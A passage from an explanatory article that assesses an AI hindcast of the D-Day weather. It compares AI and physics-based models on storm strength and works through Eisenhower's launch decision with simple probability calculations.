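ECMWF's 2014 hindcasts did better on this point. All three for 6 June captured the main development, including a low over the North Sea, which suggests that the surviving readings contained enough information to avoid the mistake. But the two projects probably started from different analyses, and the 2014 ones included some upper-air readings that ERA5 may lack. Errors in the upper winds could have sent the AI model's low the wrong way, so the comparison doesn't show that physics-based models forecast better than AI.

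The starting time could also explain the difference. The university didn't give a starting time, and ECMWF's results for 5 June changed completely when the forecast started a day later. The cleanest test would run an AI ensemble and a physics-based ensemble from the same analysis at the same hour.

The Faroe Islands logs suggest that the storm was slightly stronger than in the reconstruction. If so, the AI model may have started with a storm that was too weak, and comparing its forecasts with the same reconstruction would also understate its error.

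### Do AI models usually get storms wrong in this way?

Dacre and colleagues tracked 1,008 storms across the northern hemisphere between October 2023 and March 2024, and compared seven AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model. The AI models predicted the storms' paths about as well as the physics-based model up to ten days ahead. Two of them, ECMWF's AIFS and a Chinese model called FuXi, did better four to eight days ahead.

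The AI models did worse on storm strength, and all seven made the peak winds too weak, even six hours ahead. Compared with ERA5, which has a similar grid, the better models' peak winds were still 1 to 1.5 metres per second (2 to 3 mph) too low. The forecast lows were also too shallow on average, by up to 5 hPa at ten days in four of the models and about 10 hPa in the other three. ECMWF's physics-based model showed no such bias in the wind, and almost none in the pressure for the first eight days.

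One likely cause is that most training methods penalise the square of the error, which favours forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the wind at some place is equally likely to be 10 or 20 metres per second. Predicting 15 is always off by 5, so the average squared error is 25. Predicting 20 is right half the time and off by 10 the other half, so the average squared error is 50. The model therefore learns to predict 15, even though that wind speed will not occur.

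Scientists can train an ensemble model with a score that rewards a realistic range of outcomes. ECMWF does this for its AI ensemble with a version of the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \overline{|x_i - y|} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{|x_i - x_j|}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the forecasts in the ensemble, $y$ is what happened, and the bars mean averages over all forecasts or all pairs. A lower score is better. If half the forecasts have 10 and half have 20, the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 whether the wind turns out to be 10 or 20. If all the forecasts have 15, the score is 5. The score therefore rewards a model for keeping the strong wind in some of its forecasts.

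*Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) compared the two kinds of training in forecasts of two recent storms, Amy and Éowyn. The ensemble model often represented the extremes better than ECMWF's single-forecast AI model, but both still underestimated the peak winds. A related conference abstract, *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), reported that ECMWF's AI forecasts of temperature improved on the physics-based ones during long spells of high pressure in winter, when the physics-based model has long-standing errors.

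These weaknesses only partly explain what went wrong with the D-Day forecast. A model that makes winds too weak would tend to make 6 June too calm, but the main error was that the storm left too quickly, which isn't typical of these models. Dacre and colleagues found that four of the seven models moved storms at about the right speed for the first week, while the other three moved them too slowly from the fourth day onwards.

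An AI model should also get the D-Day wind roughly right if it puts the low-pressure system in the right place. Hewitt, Volonté and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the forecast skill of machine-learning weather prediction models*, tested eight AI models on six damaging British windstorms. The models generally predicted the strongest winds well when these came from broad streams of air, but underestimated them when they came from small features close to the storm's centre. On D-Day, the force 4 to 5 wind over the Channel came mostly from the large-scale pressure pattern, hundreds of kilometres from the low.

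Storm Amy took a path partly similar to that of the D-Day low. In October 2025 it crossed the far north of Scotland, stalled north of Shetland and then turned towards Norway. ECMWF's AI models, starting from modern observations a day or two earlier, forecast the track reasonably well. This shows that AI models can forecast a low that lingers near Scotland, which makes the sparse readings of 1944 a more plausible source of the D-Day error, though one storm isn't enough to prove it.

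Hewitt and colleagues concluded that current AI models should not replace physics-based ones as the main tool for forecasting dangerous British windstorms, but could usefully add to them. ECMWF expects finer grids and better training to narrow many of the gaps soon. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an AI system, now running in real time, that skips the analysis and forecasts directly from observations. It is unclear whether such a system could work with the 1944 readings, which include no satellite data.

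### Did the AI "falter"?

The university headlined its announcement "AI D-Day weather forecast falters under pressure". The headline is fair about the forecast for 6 June but misleading about the decisions. Charlton-Perez said that Stagg, with the AI forecast to support him, would probably have made the same call to delay.

The university did not say whether Eisenhower would still have gone ahead on the 6th. He probably would have, because the AI forecast was more encouraging than the actual weather, and he had already accepted Stagg's forecast of conditions outside the written limits.

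A perfect forecast might have made the decision harder, because it would have shown Eisenhower a force 4 to 5 wind and a rough sea. If he had waited for better conditions, the next suitable tides would have coincided with the gale. The AI forecast's optimism would therefore have done little harm to the choice of date, but it could still have left the crews badly prepared for the rough sea.

According to the announcement's opening line, which goes further than the headline, "today's best weather computers" would have struggled to predict the D-Day weather accurately. All the results in the announcement come from AI forecasts, but many of the best current forecasts still come from physics-based models. ECMWF's hindcast from 4 June, made with a model now more than a decade old, got conditions over the Channel roughly right.

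Charlton-Perez also said that Stagg "would likely have defied his colleagues". That matches the film more closely than the historical record. Two of the three forecasting teams already opposed landing on the 5th when Stagg advised against it, so an AI forecast would have strengthened the majority's case.

The same university had been much more positive about AI two years earlier, in a study also led by Charlton-Perez. The University of Reading's *AI weather forecasts captured Ciaran’s destructive path* (2024) said that AI could predict the path and intensity of major storms quickly and accurately. But according to Dacre and colleagues, none of the models in that study captured Storm Ciarán's peak wind near the surface. The two studies' findings are quite similar despite the contrasting headlines. In both, AI got much of the large-scale storm right but made the wind too weak.

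### What would a 30% risk have meant to Eisenhower?

If all 50 forecasts counted equally, 15 of them had winds above the limit. With so few forecasts, chance alone gives the figure a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. Errors that all 50 share could be larger. Since AI models tend to make winds too weak, the true risk was probably above 30%.

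If the researchers used the planners' limit of force 3 for onshore winds, the wind on the day exceeded it. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because an event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. The landings succeeded anyway, so exceeding the limit did not mean they would fail.

Persson called the D-Day forecast an early and well-documented example of "decision-making under meteorological uncertainty". With a probability for the wind, we can work through the decision. Let $s$ be the chance of a successful landing if the wind stays within the limit, and $r$ the lower chance if it doesn't. If the wind has a 70% chance of staying within the limit on the 6th, the overall chance of success is $0.7s + 0.3r$.

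Now suppose a later date has a chance $q$ of acceptable wind, and the delay itself lowers the chance of success by $d$, because of lost secrecy and the extra time for the Germans to prepare. The overall chance is then $qs + (1-q)r - d$. Going on the 6th is the better choice if

$$q < 0.7 + \frac{d}{s-r}$$

If the delay cost nothing, Eisenhower should have waited only for a date with more than a 70% chance of acceptable wind. With a cost, the later date had to be better still. Suppose the landings had an 80% chance of success in acceptable wind and 50% otherwise, and that waiting two weeks would have cost 6 percentage points. (These numbers are invented too.) The later date would then have needed a 90% chance:

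$$0.7 + \frac{0.06}{0.8 - 0.5} = 0.9$$

Nobody could have promised that for 19 June. The 13-to-one odds that Hogben remembered mean a chance of about 7%, but they covered all the requirements, not only the wind. The British Chiefs of Staff's count of quiet spells is a better guide to the wind. It lists 19 spells of at least four days in ten Junes, which make up at least 76 of the 300 days, or about 25%. Shorter spells would raise the share, but probably not to 70%.

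The calculation leaves out one benefit of waiting. Eisenhower could have checked a new forecast before the 19th and refused to go. That benefit was limited because the only other date was the 20th, when the weather would probably have been much the same, and Hogben remembered July as too late.

The same reasoning supports the first postponement. Moving the landings from the 5th to the 6th was a much smaller setback than a two-week delay, so a risk only slightly above 30% on the 5th would have justified the move. The university gave no percentage for the 5th, but Charlton-Perez's description suggests the risk was at least that high.

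The 6th is still the better choice if the AI forecast was too optimistic. With the same invented numbers, a true risk of 50% lowers the chance needed to justify waiting for the later date from 90% to 70%, which is probably still too high for June weather. If the risk was 70%, the chance needed falls to 50%, and the decision would have been close.
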